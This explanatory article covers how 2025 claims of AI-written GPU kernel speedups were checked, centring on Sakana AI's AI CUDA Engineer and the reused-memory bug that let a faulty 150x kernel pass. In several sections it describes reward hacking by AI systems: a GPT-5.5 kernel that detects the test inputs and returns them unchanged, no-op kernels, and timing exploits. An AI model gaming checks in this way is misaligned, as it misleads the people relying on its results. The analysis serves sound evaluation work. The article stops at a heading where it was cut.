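# AI-Generated GPU Kernel Speedup Claims of 2025 and How They Were Checked

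## What is a GPU kernel, and what does a speedup figure compare?

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. AI systems do most of their computing in kernels, so faster kernels make AI cheaper to run. During 2025, several companies and research groups announced that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could write kernels that ran much faster than the ones engineers ordinarily use. In the best-known announcement, in February, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Within a day, outsiders found that one of its most publicized kernels was slower than the code it replaced.

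### Kernels and their cost

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. *Programming Model*, a chapter of Nvidia's CUDA guide, defines a kernel as any function that a program starts on the GPU. A program on the computer's main processor launches the kernel, which starts many threads, often millions, that all run the same code. Each thread uses its position to determine which data to handle. If the job is to add two long lists of numbers, thread 5,000 adds the 5,000th pair.

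*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. A footnote suggests the savings could reach tens of billions, because good kernels often cut data center costs by 30% and companies spend so much on data centers. Human specialists often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring them only pays off for code that runs for a very long time. METR calculated that optimizing a piece of PyTorch code with OpenAI's o3-mini model paid for itself after about 27 hours of running on one H100, an Nvidia data center GPU.

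Writing a correct kernel is usually much easier than writing a fast one. A GPU has a large, slow main memory and small amounts of fast memory on the chip. A kernel that repeatedly accesses main memory leaves the arithmetic units idle. The programmer therefore has to cut the data into tiles that fit in the on-chip memory, reuse each tile as often as possible and load the next one while the current one is in use.

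*Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a blog post by cudaforfun, documents this work for matrix multiplication. It starts with a kernel that another engineer had tuned for an older Nvidia card. On the H100, that kernel ran at 32 trillion operations per second, about 4% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix operations. Using Tensor Cores, special circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, along with the H100's hardware for loading tiles, raised the rate to 317 trillion. Larger tiles raised it to 423 trillion, and overlapping the loading with the arithmetic raised it to 498 trillion. A still larger tile cut the rate to 123 trillion because each thread ran out of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. Spreading the same tile over more threads raised the rate to 610 trillion. The final version was 7% faster than cuBLAS at one matrix size.

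Engineers must repeat much of this effort for each generation of hardware. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to the H100's generation of GPUs took two more years.

### PyTorch eager and torch.compile

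Most AI researchers do not write kernels. They work in PyTorch, a Python library that supplies a ready-made kernel for each common operation. By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which executes each operation separately as the program reaches it. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant and then sets all negative numbers to zero (an operation called ReLU). Eager mode typically launches three kernels, writing the intermediate results to main memory and reading them back between kernels. Combining all three steps into a single kernel, which programmers call fusion, avoids these transfers.

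PyTorch has a built-in compiler, torch.compile, that performs fusion automatically. It collects a sequence of operations before running them and generates combined kernels. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PyTorch 2*, tested it on more than 180 real models on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, and reported an average speedup of 2.27 times for running models and 1.41 times for training them. Using it takes roughly one extra line of code, so a generated kernel that is twice as fast as eager mode may be no faster than what torch.compile already provides. On small single operations, however, the compiler adds some overhead, and Ouyang and colleagues sometimes found it slower than eager mode.

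### How KernelBench works

Most of the 2025 claims rest on KernelBench, the benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, described in February 2025. It has 250 tasks, each a short PyTorch program that a language model must replace with a faster equivalent. They fall into three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplications, convolutions and loss functions. PyTorch already calls expert-written kernels for these, so there may be little left to gain.
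- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which reward fusion. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the authors' own introduction to the benchmark, a script picked one heavy operation and two to five light ones at random, and a language model then wrote the PyTorch code.
- Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, such as the image classifier AlexNet and the small language model MiniGPT.

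The authors checked the tasks by hand, although some later turned out to be faulty.

An evaluation harness is the code that tests and times each candidate. It generates five sets of random inputs of a fixed shape, runs the original program and the candidate on each set, and compares the outputs. Because a different order of arithmetic changes the rounding, the harness accepts differences within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01, which the Stanford lab itself calls generous. It then runs each program three times as a warm-up, times 100 more runs, and takes the mean of those 100.

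On their first attempt, the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested beat eager mode on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. DeepSeek R1 had the best Level 2 result, 36%, which rose to 72% when it could revise its code over ten rounds using error messages and timings. A few kernels achieved much larger speedups than the rest. One task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The PyTorch program built the whole diagonal matrix, including the zeros, while the generated kernel only scaled each row and finished 13 times faster. The speedup was real, but much of it came from the inefficiency of the original program.

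### Speedups and their averages

A speedup is the running time of the baseline, the existing implementation, divided by the running time of the new kernel:

speedup = T(baseline) / T(new kernel)

If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2, usually written 2x. A value below 1 means the new kernel is slower.

Announcements usually summarize hundreds of speedups, and the choice of summary can affect the reported figure more than the kernels do. For example, five invented speedups of 0.5x, 0.8x, 1x, 2x and 100x have a mean of about 20.9x but a median of 1x.

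| Summary | All five | Without the 100x |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle value) | 1.0x | 0.9x |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 2.4x | 0.95x |
| Arithmetic mean (sum divided by five) | 20.9x | 1.08x |
| Maximum | 100x | 2x |

All four summaries in the middle column are correct, but the arithmetic mean is a poor guide because a single outlier supplies nearly all of it. It also treats gains and losses unevenly. If one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, their arithmetic mean is 1.25x, although nothing has improved overall. The geometric mean gives 1x for that pair, which is why careful work on speedups tends to use it. But in the example, one outlier still raised the geometric mean from 0.95x to 2.4x. If each of the five baselines took one millisecond, a program that used all five new kernels would run only 1.05 times as fast.

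Gaps like this occur in practice. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the kernel-writing system KernelBlaster with an arithmetic mean speedup of 10.2x and a geometric mean of 2.6x on KernelBench's Level 2.

Other conventions also change the reported figure. METR counted every failure to beat the original program as 1x, because a user would then keep the original. In the invented set, that rule raises the geometric mean from 2.4x to 2.9x. Instead of an average, Ouyang and colleagues reported fast_p, the share of all tasks on which the kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p. With p set to 1, the invented set scores 40%, and it would score the same if the outlier were 3x.

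### Four things behind every figure

Any speedup figure depends on whether the kernel's output is correct, how the harness measures time, what the baseline is, and which numerical precision the kernel and the baseline each use.

The output matters because a kernel that skips part of the job will finish sooner. How much a test catches depends on its inputs and its tolerance, and researchers have not agreed on a standard for either. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system where one AI agent writes kernels and another criticizes them, allowed a difference of 0.0001, a hundredth of KernelBench's tolerance.

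GPU kernels are hard to time because the main processor launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that stops too early records only part of the work. Very short tasks are also hard to compare because every launch takes a little time regardless of what the kernel does. KernelBench's original ReLU task ran for 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, so short that the launch time could hide any difference between a good kernel and a bad one. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the task in a later revision, *KernelBench v0.1*, so that it took about 7 milliseconds. In matrix multiplication, the values in the matrices also affect the measured speed. *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, part of the documentation for Google's numerical library JAX, advises readers not to believe matrix multiplication benchmarks that don't specify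 how the input data are distributed.

A kernel's speedup depends on the baseline, which can be eager mode, torch.compile or an expert's hand-tuned kernel. It also depends on settings, most importantly precision, the number format used in the computation. The standard format, FP32, uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, which makes them faster but less exact. With Nvidia's TF32, the data stay in FP32, but the Tensor Cores multiply them with fewer digits, up to eight times faster.

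If the new kernel uses TF32 and the baseline does not, most of the measured speedup may come from the format. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested this with kernels that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written for Level 2. When they switched on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline and changed nothing else, the geometric mean speedup fell from 1.67x to 0.88x, meaning the kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

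### Why a search finds the holes in its test

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward, whether or not there is any intention to cheat. The same team at Meta and Stanford describes a plain case, again from GPT-5.5. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so it leaves the standard test inputs, which all lay between 0 and 1, unchanged. The model wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and, if it matched, returned the input as it was. The harness accepted the output and recorded a speedup of 374x.

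More random inputs of the same kind would not have exposed it, because a kernel that relies on a regularity in the inputs will pass every set that shares it. Ouyang and colleagues had tested 100 generated kernels on both five and 100 sets of inputs, and no kernel passed some sets and failed others. That is good evidence that five sets are enough to catch ordinary mistakes.

The Stanford lab lists other patterns in its revision of the benchmark. Some candidates contain a new kernel but never call it, and use PyTorch to do the work instead. Others run their computation where the timer does not measure it, and some compute nothing and pass because the correct answer is still in memory.

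Wrong kernels that pass the test may be rare among those a model writes and still dominate the ones people hear about. Most kernel-writing systems generate many candidates, discard those that fail the test and keep the fastest of the rest. Suppose a system tries 1,000 candidates for one task. Four hundred are correct, and the best of them reaches a 1.5x speedup. The test rejects 599 of the 600 wrong ones, but the last passes and measures 40x because it skips most of the work. The system reports that kernel because it is the fastest one left. Choosing the fastest kernel therefore favors errors that save time, as well as timing mistakes that inflate the speedup. Generating more candidates makes the problem worse, since each is another chance to hit a gap in the test.

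METR ran into this with its own system, which tried each task up to 300 times. Its staff had already removed 45 weak tasks from KernelBench's three levels, but when they read the solutions by hand, they found one result that was "way too fast", apparently because the kernel had picked up the reference program's answer from reused memory.

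## What did Sakana AI announce in February 2025?

On February 20, 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to turn PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then searches for faster versions. In its launch post, reproduced in the AI newsletter The Current, the company claimed a "10-100x speedup over common machine learning operations". It also claimed that the system produced kernels up to five times faster than CUDA kernels already in common production use. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported both claims, along with a speedup of about 57x for multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix.

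Some press coverage went further. ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*, a news item based on a Nikkei Asia report, applied the figure to training. The system did not generate code for training, which needs both a forward pass, in which a model computes an output from an input, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the paper released with the announcement, covered only the forward pass.

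Besides the paper, Sakana published a project page, a leaderboard of the fastest kernels for each KernelBench task with their source code, and an archive of kernels that anyone could download and run.

### The original figures and the revised ones

Sakana changed some of this material after outsiders found a memory bug in its evaluation code. The announcement's web address now leads to the abstract of a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The PDF of the original paper is still dated February 20, but in it Lange and colleagues credit the user who helped find the bug, so it must be a revision.

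In what appears to be the original abstract, preserved on the project page, Lange and colleagues claimed "remarkable speedups of up to 381x and 147x". The 381x was for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of each image separately, and the 147x was for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The revised abstract omits both figures and instead cites speedups of at least 50x for diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions. In the revised paper's charts, the speedup is about 4x for instance normalization and 4.4x for the best run on lower triangular matrices.

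The project page and the revised paper report the same median speedups, 1.34x over all tasks and 1.52x over the successful ones. A correction of this kind can easily leave the median unchanged, because a task that falls from 381x to 4x is still in the upper half of the list. Except where noted, the figures below come from the revised paper.

### How the system worked

The AI CUDA Engineer had four stages, the first of which simplified the PyTorch program. KernelBench tasks are PyTorch modules, which bundle an operation with its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A language model rewrote each module as a plain function that receives the weights as inputs, and the system compared the two versions on random data. Lange and colleagues added this stage because the models struggled to translate modules directly into CUDA. All the models they tested could convert the Level 1 and 2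 tasks. Of the 50 full networks in Level 3, OpenAI's o1 converted all 50 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet converted 42.

In the second stage, a model translated the function into CUDA. The harness compiled the result and compared its output with PyTorch's. If the code failed to compile or gave the wrong numbers, another call to a language model summarized the error, and the translator tried again with that summary in its prompt. With ten independent attempts per task, OpenAI's o1-preview translated 63 of the 100 Level 1 tasks. It translated 89 when each attempt could build on the errors of the previous one.

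The text of Sakana AI's paper states that o1-preview translated about 91.6% of all 250 tasks, but the tables list only 218 successes for that model, or 87.2%. The higher figure matches the 229 tasks that at least one of the models translated.

Some translations contained little new GPU code. The published translation of ResNet18, an image classifier, is a C++ program that calls PyTorch's own convolution and normalization functions. It ran 1.04 times as fast as eager mode. The third stage raised this to about 1.4 times, mainly by fusing an addition with the ReLU that follows it.

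The third stage was an evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly generates variants and builds on the best. It ran for ten generations of four candidates each, or 40 per task. The language models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o proposed the candidates. The prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the model could infer what had helped. It also included general advice, such as changing how the kernel groups its threads, and data from profilers, which measure how a program uses the hardware.

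The system sometimes prompted a model to combine existing kernels, a step called crossover, after the term in genetic algorithms. It sorted the kernels into three groups by code similarity, took the fastest from each group and asked the model to combine their strengths. On lower triangular matrices, the search produced the 4.4x result with crossover in every second generation, but reached only 0.65x with crossover in every fourth and 0.49x without it. On the other five tasks in this comparison, the best setting beat the worst by a third or less, so luck may explain part of the gap on triangular matrices.

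In the fourth stage, the system drew on its earlier successful kernels, which it kept in what Sakana called an innovation archive. For a new task, it looked up the most similar PyTorch programs in the archive and added their kernels to the prompt as examples. With these examples, the models translated six of 15 tasks on which they had previously failed. Three of the six new kernels matched PyTorch's speed, and the other three ran at 0.01x to 0.03x, or 30 to 100 times slower.

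Sakana AI estimates that each kernel costs $15 in language model fees and takes less than two hours, including testing and profiling. If the $15 covers the whole search for one task, all 250 tasks would cost $3,750.

### The typical speedup

The results were much more modest than the headline claim. Lange and colleagues timed the kernels on an H100 and compared them with both eager mode and torch.compile. A task counts as a success in their table if the kernel is at least as fast as the baseline.

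| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over eager, all tasks | 1.13x | 1.54x | 1.29x | 1.34x |
| Median speedup over eager, successes only | 1.52x | 1.63x | 1.42x | 1.52x |
| Successes against eager | 63 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 186 of 250 |
| Median speedup over torch.compile, all tasks | 2.53x | 1.45x | 0.92x | 1.49x |
| Successes against torch.compile | 69 of 100 | 61 of 100 | 19 of 50 | 149 of 250 |

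The 1.52x figure in the abstract excludes the 64 tasks where the system failed to match PyTorch. Counting ties as successes also makes the result look better, since a translation that mostly calls PyTorch's own functions can easily reach 1x. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 186 successes as 75% of operations optimized "better than torch", although an unknown number of them only matched PyTorch.

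Across all levels, the kernels have a higher median speedup over torch.compile than over PyTorch's eager mode, but only because torch.compile often slows down the single operations in Level 1. Sakana AI advises readers to rely on Levels 2 and 3 for this comparison. On Level 3, whose tasks most resemble real models, the median kernel was slower than what torch.compile produces.

Six days before the announcement, METR had reported speedups of a similar size. Its system sped up a filtered set of KernelBench tasks by an average of 1.81x with o3-mini, and 2.01x using the best result from several models. Lange and colleagues criticize METR for reporting averages, which they say make robustness hard to judge. The criticism is fair, but Sakana's headline used the upper end of the range, which is even less informative about the typical task.

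### The tasks behind the large figures

The charts in the revised paper highlight results for 70 tasks. Only four of them reach 10x, the lower end of the range in the headline. Three are from Level 2 and one is from Level 1; the best Level 3 result is about 7x. The paper's tables give these speedups:

| Task | Over eager, after translation | Over eager, after search | Over torch.compile, after search |
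|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean | 112x | 85x | 74x |
| ConvTranspose3d-Mean-Add-Softmax-Tanh | 59x | 84x | 66x |
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 40x | 57x | 58x |
| Matmul-Sum-Max-AvgPool-LogSumExp-LogSumExp | 11x | 21x | 14x |

The long names list the operations in each sequence. Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean, for example, applies a convolution to three-dimensional data, normalizes the result in groups of channels and takes the mean.

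Most of each large speedup over eager mode was already present after translation, before the prompts asked for speed. For Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean, the table lists a lower speedup after the evolutionary search than before it. Although the search was the most elaborate part of the system, the largest speedups depended mainly on peculiarities of the tasks that allowed a kernel to skip most of the work in the PyTorch program.

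The exact values also vary from place to place. For the diagonal matrix, the paper's table gives 56.76x, while its chart and Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer* leaderboard give 54.40x. For Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean, the leaderboard lists the top two kernels at 128.51x and the next 18 at 112.45x, a ratio of almost exactly 8 to 7. That is consistent with running times of 7 and 8 microseconds against a baseline of about 900 microseconds, so a difference of one microsecond would account for the gap between the two speedups. These kernels take even less time than the ReLU task that Stanford's lab later enlarged.

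The system did badly on ordinary matrix multiplication. One Level 1 task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The best kernel for it on Sakana AI's leaderboard takes 5.11 milliseconds and has a speedup of 0.07x, so it is about 14 times slower than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues attribute such results to PyTorch's already highly optimized matrix multiplication code, and found that the language models often struggled to use Tensor Cores. Matrix multiplication is among the most common operations in machine learning, so the launch post's phrase "common machine learning operations" was misleading.

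### The archive and the company's checks

Sakana released the archive under a license that lets anyone reuse it. Each entry includes the PyTorch reference program, the generated kernel, its speedups, profiling data and any error messages. The company hoped others would use the archive to train open models to write better CUDA code, so inaccurate labels could also affect those models.

The paper's summary lists 30,615 kernels, an average of about 122 per task, and labels 17,481 of them correct. About half of those, 8,690, are faster than eager mode. The Level 3 row seems to contain a mistake. It lists 3,271 correct kernels and 2,249 incorrect ones, but its two kinds of error, failures to run and wrong results, add up to 3,271. On the other two levels, the errors add up to the number of incorrect kernels. The two Level 3 figures are probably swapped, in which case the archive has 16,459 kernels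 labeled correct.

Sakana described the archive as a "verified" dataset. It labeled a kernel correct if the kernel passed the company's own harness, where outsiders found the memory bug.

Unlike METR, Lange and colleagues did not remove weak tasks from KernelBench. In the revised paper, just before describing the bug, they write that they also "sanity-check" their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and for the absence of "exploitative/trivial CUDA code". This is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard. One of the 112x kernels for Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean never reads the input data and performs no convolution. It averages the normalization step's bias values and copies the result to the output, as a comment at the top of its source code explains.

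## How did a kernel pass the correctness test without doing the work?

The kernel passed because the right answer was already in memory when the kernel started. PyTorch had run first and left a copy of its result in a block of GPU memory. The kernel then received that block for its output and overwrote little or none of it, so the correct numbers were still there when the harness checked the output. Users of X worked out most of this on February 20 and 21, 2025, within about a day of Sakana AI's announcement.

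### The posts of February 20 and 21

One user tried the published kernels and could not reproduce the speedups. Another, who posts as main_horse, found that an example with a claimed 150x speedup ran about three times slower than PyTorch.

main_horse then ran PyTorch's version and Sakana's kernel one after the other and compared their outputs. The outputs matched when PyTorch ran first, but not when the kernel ran first. main_horse suspected that the kernel was somehow picking up PyTorch's result through reused memory. This is the user whom Lange and colleagues credit in their revised paper.

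Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pasted the code into o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini model set to reason at greater length, and asked what was wrong with it. By his account, the model found an error in 11 seconds and wrote a correction. The corrected kernel gave the right output and consistent timings, and it ran three times slower than PyTorch. Beyer called the original error subtle, but he thought two benchmark runs "with wildly different results should make them stop and think". TechCrunch reported the findings on February 21, and Sakana soon acknowledged the fault.

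Four models proposed kernels in Sakana's search. One of them, o3-mini, was closely related to the model Beyer used and may have helped write the faulty code. The search relied on the harness to check whether kernels were correct, and the faulty kernel had passed.

### Which kernel it was

The example was very probably task 15 of KernelBench's Level 1, which multiplies two lower triangular matrices. The launch post no longer appears at its original address, so this is inferred from other evidence. Lange and colleagues originally claimed a 147x speedup for this task, which rounds to 150x, and the only other speedup above 100x in their original abstract was 381x for instance normalization. Beyer also argued that such simple code had no chance of beating cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, which is a natural comparison only if the kernel multiplied matrices.

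The revised paper supports the same conclusion. In its charts, the first CUDA translation of task 15 runs at 0.36x, or 2.8 times slower than PyTorch, close to the slowdown that main_horse and Beyer reported. The charts also show results for 14 settings of the search on this task, though some may be the same run plotted more than once. Nine ended slower than PyTorch, and the best reached 4.4x, far below 147x.

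A short calculation would have shown that 147x was implausible. Multiplying two matrices with N rows and N columns in the ordinary way takes N × N × N multiplications of single numbers. With lower triangular matrices, a kernel can skip every multiplication that involves one of the zeros above the diagonal. The number left is

N(N + 1)(N + 2) / 6

which for large N is about one sixth of the full number. PyTorch's program performs the full multiplication. A kernel that used the hardware as efficiently as cuBLAS and skipped every zero would therefore run about six times faster, and 147x would require a further factor of almost 25. Switching from FP32 to TF32 can supply a factor of eight at most, which brings the total to 48x. The 4.4x in the revised paper fits under the sixfold limit without any change of format.

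Beyer's rule about cuBLAS is therefore slightly too strong, because cuBLAS does unnecessary work on this task and a simpler kernel could in principle beat it by skipping that work. He was still right to treat the size of the speedup as a warning. Shane Gu, another AI researcher, complained on February 21 that Sakana had announced its results without even an intuitive test. His post is included in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a wiki page that collects Japanese reactions.

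The 381x speedup claimed for instance normalization was suspicious for a similar reason. That operation does little arithmetic, so its running time depends mostly on how often it moves the data to and from main memory. Any correct kernel has to read every number at least once and write every result. PyTorch may make a few more passes over the data than necessary, but nowhere near 381 times as many. The speedup fell to about 4x in the revised paper, so this kernel may have had the same fault, but the posts by main_horse and Beyer were only about the 150x example.

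### How PyTorch reuses memory

Requesting memory from the GPU's driver is slow and can make the GPU wait. PyTorch's caching allocator avoids most of these requests by keeping freed memory in a pool and reusing it.

A tensor, PyTorch's term for an array of numbers, keeps its block of memory as long as some variable in the program refers to it. When the last reference disappears, the block returns to the pool with its contents intact, because erasing them takes time and the next user normally overwrites them anyway. For each new request, the allocator looks for the smallest free block that is large enough. So code that requests exactly as much memory as other code has just released is likely to get the same block.

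The allocator can hand over a block of memory immediately. *Cross-stream memory management* (Feng, 2026) explains that the allocator knows only which stream a program allocated a tensor on. A stream is a queue of GPU work that runs in order. PyTorch's operations and a generated kernel normally share one stream, so PyTorch has always finished writing to a block before the kernel uses it. This makes the reuse safe for ordinary programs, but it also means that a kernel's output block can already contain a complete result from PyTorch.

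A kernel that Lange and colleagues published for another task, the multiplication of two transposed matrices, shows how the output block enters the picture. Nothing suggests that this kernel is faulty. Before launching it, the surrounding C++ code calls a function named torch::empty, which reserves memory for the output without setting its contents. The output has 1,024 rows and 2,048 columns, or 2,097,152 numbers. The code then launches 4,096 groups of 256 threads, and each thread computes and writes two numbers:

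4,096 × 256 × 2 = 2,097,152

So the threads cover the output exactly and overwrite the old contents of the block. Programmers commonly use torch::empty because it saves a little time compared with torch::zeros, which fills the block with zeros first, but it is safe only if the kernel writes every number in the block.

The 4,096 groups form a grid of 32 rows with 128 groups each, and each row of groups fills 32 rows of the output. If the language model had mistakenly written the launch instruction to start only one row of groups, the kernel would have filled only the top 32 rows of the output. The other 992 rows, 97% of the output, would still contain whatever the previous program had left there. CUDA would report no error, because nothing requires a kernel to fill the memory it receives.

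### An example with four numbers

Suppose a faulty kernel multiplies two lower triangular matrices, A with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and B with the rows (4, 0) and (5, 6). The correct product has the rows (4, 0) and (23, 18), because 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 and 3 × 6 = 18. The kernel computes the first row but never writes the second. The table shows the contents of its output block in both run orders.

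| | PyTorch runs first | The kernel runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Block before the kernel starts | 4, 0, 23, 18 (left by PyTorch) | 7, 1, 9, 2 (left by unrelated work) |
| Numbers the kernel writes | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Block after the kernel finishes | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 9, 2 |
| PyTorch's answer | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 |
| Largest difference | 0 | 16 |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |

When PyTorch runs first, the second row of the kernel's output holds values that PyTorch computed. A kernel that wrote nothing would also pass; the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calls this a "no-op" kernel.

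Testing on more inputs would not have exposed the fault, because PyTorch computes the answer for each new set before the candidate kernel runs, which also renews the leftover copy. A stricter tolerance would not have helped either, because the leftover numbers match the answer exactly. That exact match could even have been a warning sign, since rounding usually makes the results of two correct programs differ slightly.

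Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that the exploit had allowed the system "to avoid checking for correctness". The newsletter attributed those words to a Twitter user, but they come from Sakana's own statement. They are also imprecise, because in the reused-memory case the harness did run its check, but it mostly compared PyTorch's answer with a copy of that same answer.

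### Why swapping the order was a good test

The output of a correct kernel depends only on its inputs, so it should not matter what ran beforehand. Swapping the order leaves the code, the inputs and the tolerance unchanged. It changes only what is in memory when the kernel starts. Different kinds of kernel would therefore produce different patterns:

| Kernel | PyTorch first | Kernel first |
|---|---|---|
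| Correct | Pass | Pass |
| Fills its whole output with wrong numbers | Fail | Fail |
| Leaves numbers unwritten and receives a block with PyTorch's answer | Pass | Fail |
| Computes the right answer but damages its inputs | Pass | Fail |

main_horse saw a pass followed by a failure. That excludes a kernel that simply works, and it also excludes one that is wrong in the ordinary way.

Unwritten output explains both the order effect and the speed. Beyer's correction supports this explanation, because the apparent speedup disappeared once the code computed the full answer. Damaged inputs would also produce the order effect. If a kernel overwrote matrix A while computing, PyTorch would multiply the wrong numbers whenever it ran second, and the outputs would disagree. But such a kernel would still have to do all the multiplications, so damaged inputs could not account for a speedup of 150x.

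The swap can miss the fault if someone has already run PyTorch on the same inputs in the same session. PyTorch's answer may still be in the pool, and a faulty kernel could return it even when it runs first. Starting a new session or drawing new inputs removes that possibility. A more direct check is to fill the output block with a conspicuous wrong value just before the kernel runs, so that any number the kernel fails to write stands out.

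### Which block the kernel received

The order test showed that PyTorch's answer had ended up in the kernel's output, but not which of PyTorch's memory blocks the kernel had received. The published accounts do not settle the question. METR gives the most specific description, but of a different kernel, which it had removed from its own results. It believed that torch.empty, the Python counterpart of torch::empty, had been "re-allocating the same memory used by the correct reference solution". The Stanford lab also describes a memory region shared by the two programs, but does not say how they came to share it. A Japanese developer who posts as kyo_takano guessed that the result of the immediately preceding computation had passed the test.

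The simplest explanation is that the kernel received the memory block that still held PyTorch's final output. But the harness needs that output for the comparison, and the allocator cannot reassign the block while a variable refers to it. This explanation would therefore require the harness to have copied the output elsewhere and released the original, or an earlier run of PyTorch on the same inputs, such as a warm-up run, to have left a second copy in the pool.

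If the example was task 15, KernelBench's own program for the task suggests a more likely source of the correct answer. The program multiplies the two matrices and stores the product in one block of memory. It then calls a function that sets everything above the diagonal to zero and stores the result in another block. The product of two lower triangular matrices already has only zeros above the diagonal, so both blocks contain the same numbers. When the program returns, the harness keeps the second block. The first block, which is exactly the size the kernel is about to request, goes back to the pool with the complete answer still in it.

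If this explanation is right, the harness could have handled PyTorch's output properly and still accepted the faulty kernel. But it is still an inference, and confirming it would require printing the memory addresses of PyTorch's blocks and of the kernel's output during a run of Sakana's original harness.

### Why the fault also made the kernel look fast

A kernel that doesn't write some of its output numbers usually also skips the multiplications needed to compute them. The timer measures only how long the kernel runs, so the skipped work appears as a speedup.

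The reported timings suggest that the faulty kernel skipped more than 99% of the work. It was reported to run 150 times as fast as PyTorch, while Beyer's corrected version took three times as long as PyTorch, or about 450 times as long as the faulty version. This ratio is approximate because Sakana and Beyer may have used different GPUs.

The threefold slowdown that main_horse measured, apparently before anyone had corrected the code, is harder to explain, because a kernel that skips almost everything should be fast on any GPU. The measurement may have included one-time setup from the kernel's first launch, such as loading the compiled code onto the GPU. This setup can take much longer than running a kernel that does almost nothing, and it isn't repeated on the second launch. That would also fit Beyer's remark about two benchmark runs with very different results. His corrected version is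 better evidence of the kernel's true speed, and its result agrees well with the 0.36x in the revised paper.

Sakana's search could also have spread the fault. Its prompts listed earlier passing kernels from slowest to fastest, so a kernel with a false speedup of 150x would have come last, as the best example to follow. The crossover step had a similar weakness because it also favored fast kernels. A model that borrowed from the faulty kernel could easily have copied the error.

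### A fault that Sakana had already seen

kyo_takano defended Sakana against accusations of bad faith. In a post that Scrapbox also reproduces, the developer argued that the company had used matching outputs as a stand-in for matching computations, and that an unexpected behavior of CUDA had defeated this test. On this view, the flaw was unintentional and nobody could have detected it except in hindsight.

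The description of the test is accurate, but the claim about hindsight is doubtful. METR had already caught the same kind of fault by reading the code of a suspiciously fast result, and Sakana had at least as much reason to read the code behind a claimed 147x speedup on a matrix multiplication.

Sakana also knew before the launch that a kernel could pass this way. According to the original text of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article later updated with the company's apology, Sakana had thrown out some early results after discovering that the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. The company may have deleted those results without repairing the harness, or its repair may have left another way to pass without doing the work.

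Even people who look for such faults can easily miss them. In January 2026, almost a year later, *Case Study* (2026) from the AI company Wafer described a kernel with an apparent speedup of 104x. The kernel was reading garbage, but it passed Wafer's checks until the company added a test for repeatable results.

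## What did Sakana AI correct, and was it the AI that cheated?

Sakana AI apologized and removed its two largest speedups from the paper, but it kept its median figures and several results above 50x. It said its system had found a way to "cheat". Critics instead blamed the company for failing to check its results.

### The statement on X

Sakana posted a statement on February 21, 2025 (February 22 in Japan), which Scrapbox reproduces. The company thanked main_horse and wrote that combining evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox", meaning the evaluation harness. It gave the memory bug as one example and added that the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". Sakana had since strengthened its correctness tests and timing code. It promised to revise the paper and the results, and apologized for "our oversight".

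The statement contained no list of affected tasks and no corrected speedups, so readers who knew about the 150x kernel could not tell which other results to distrust.

Early coverage largely adopted the company's wording. On February 24, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* added an update quoting the statement and warning that the system "may still cheat at benchmarks". Import AI, covering the episode the same day under the label "Fun stuff – reward hacking", said some kernels were bogus because the AI had found a way to cheat.

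### From 100 times to 100 percent

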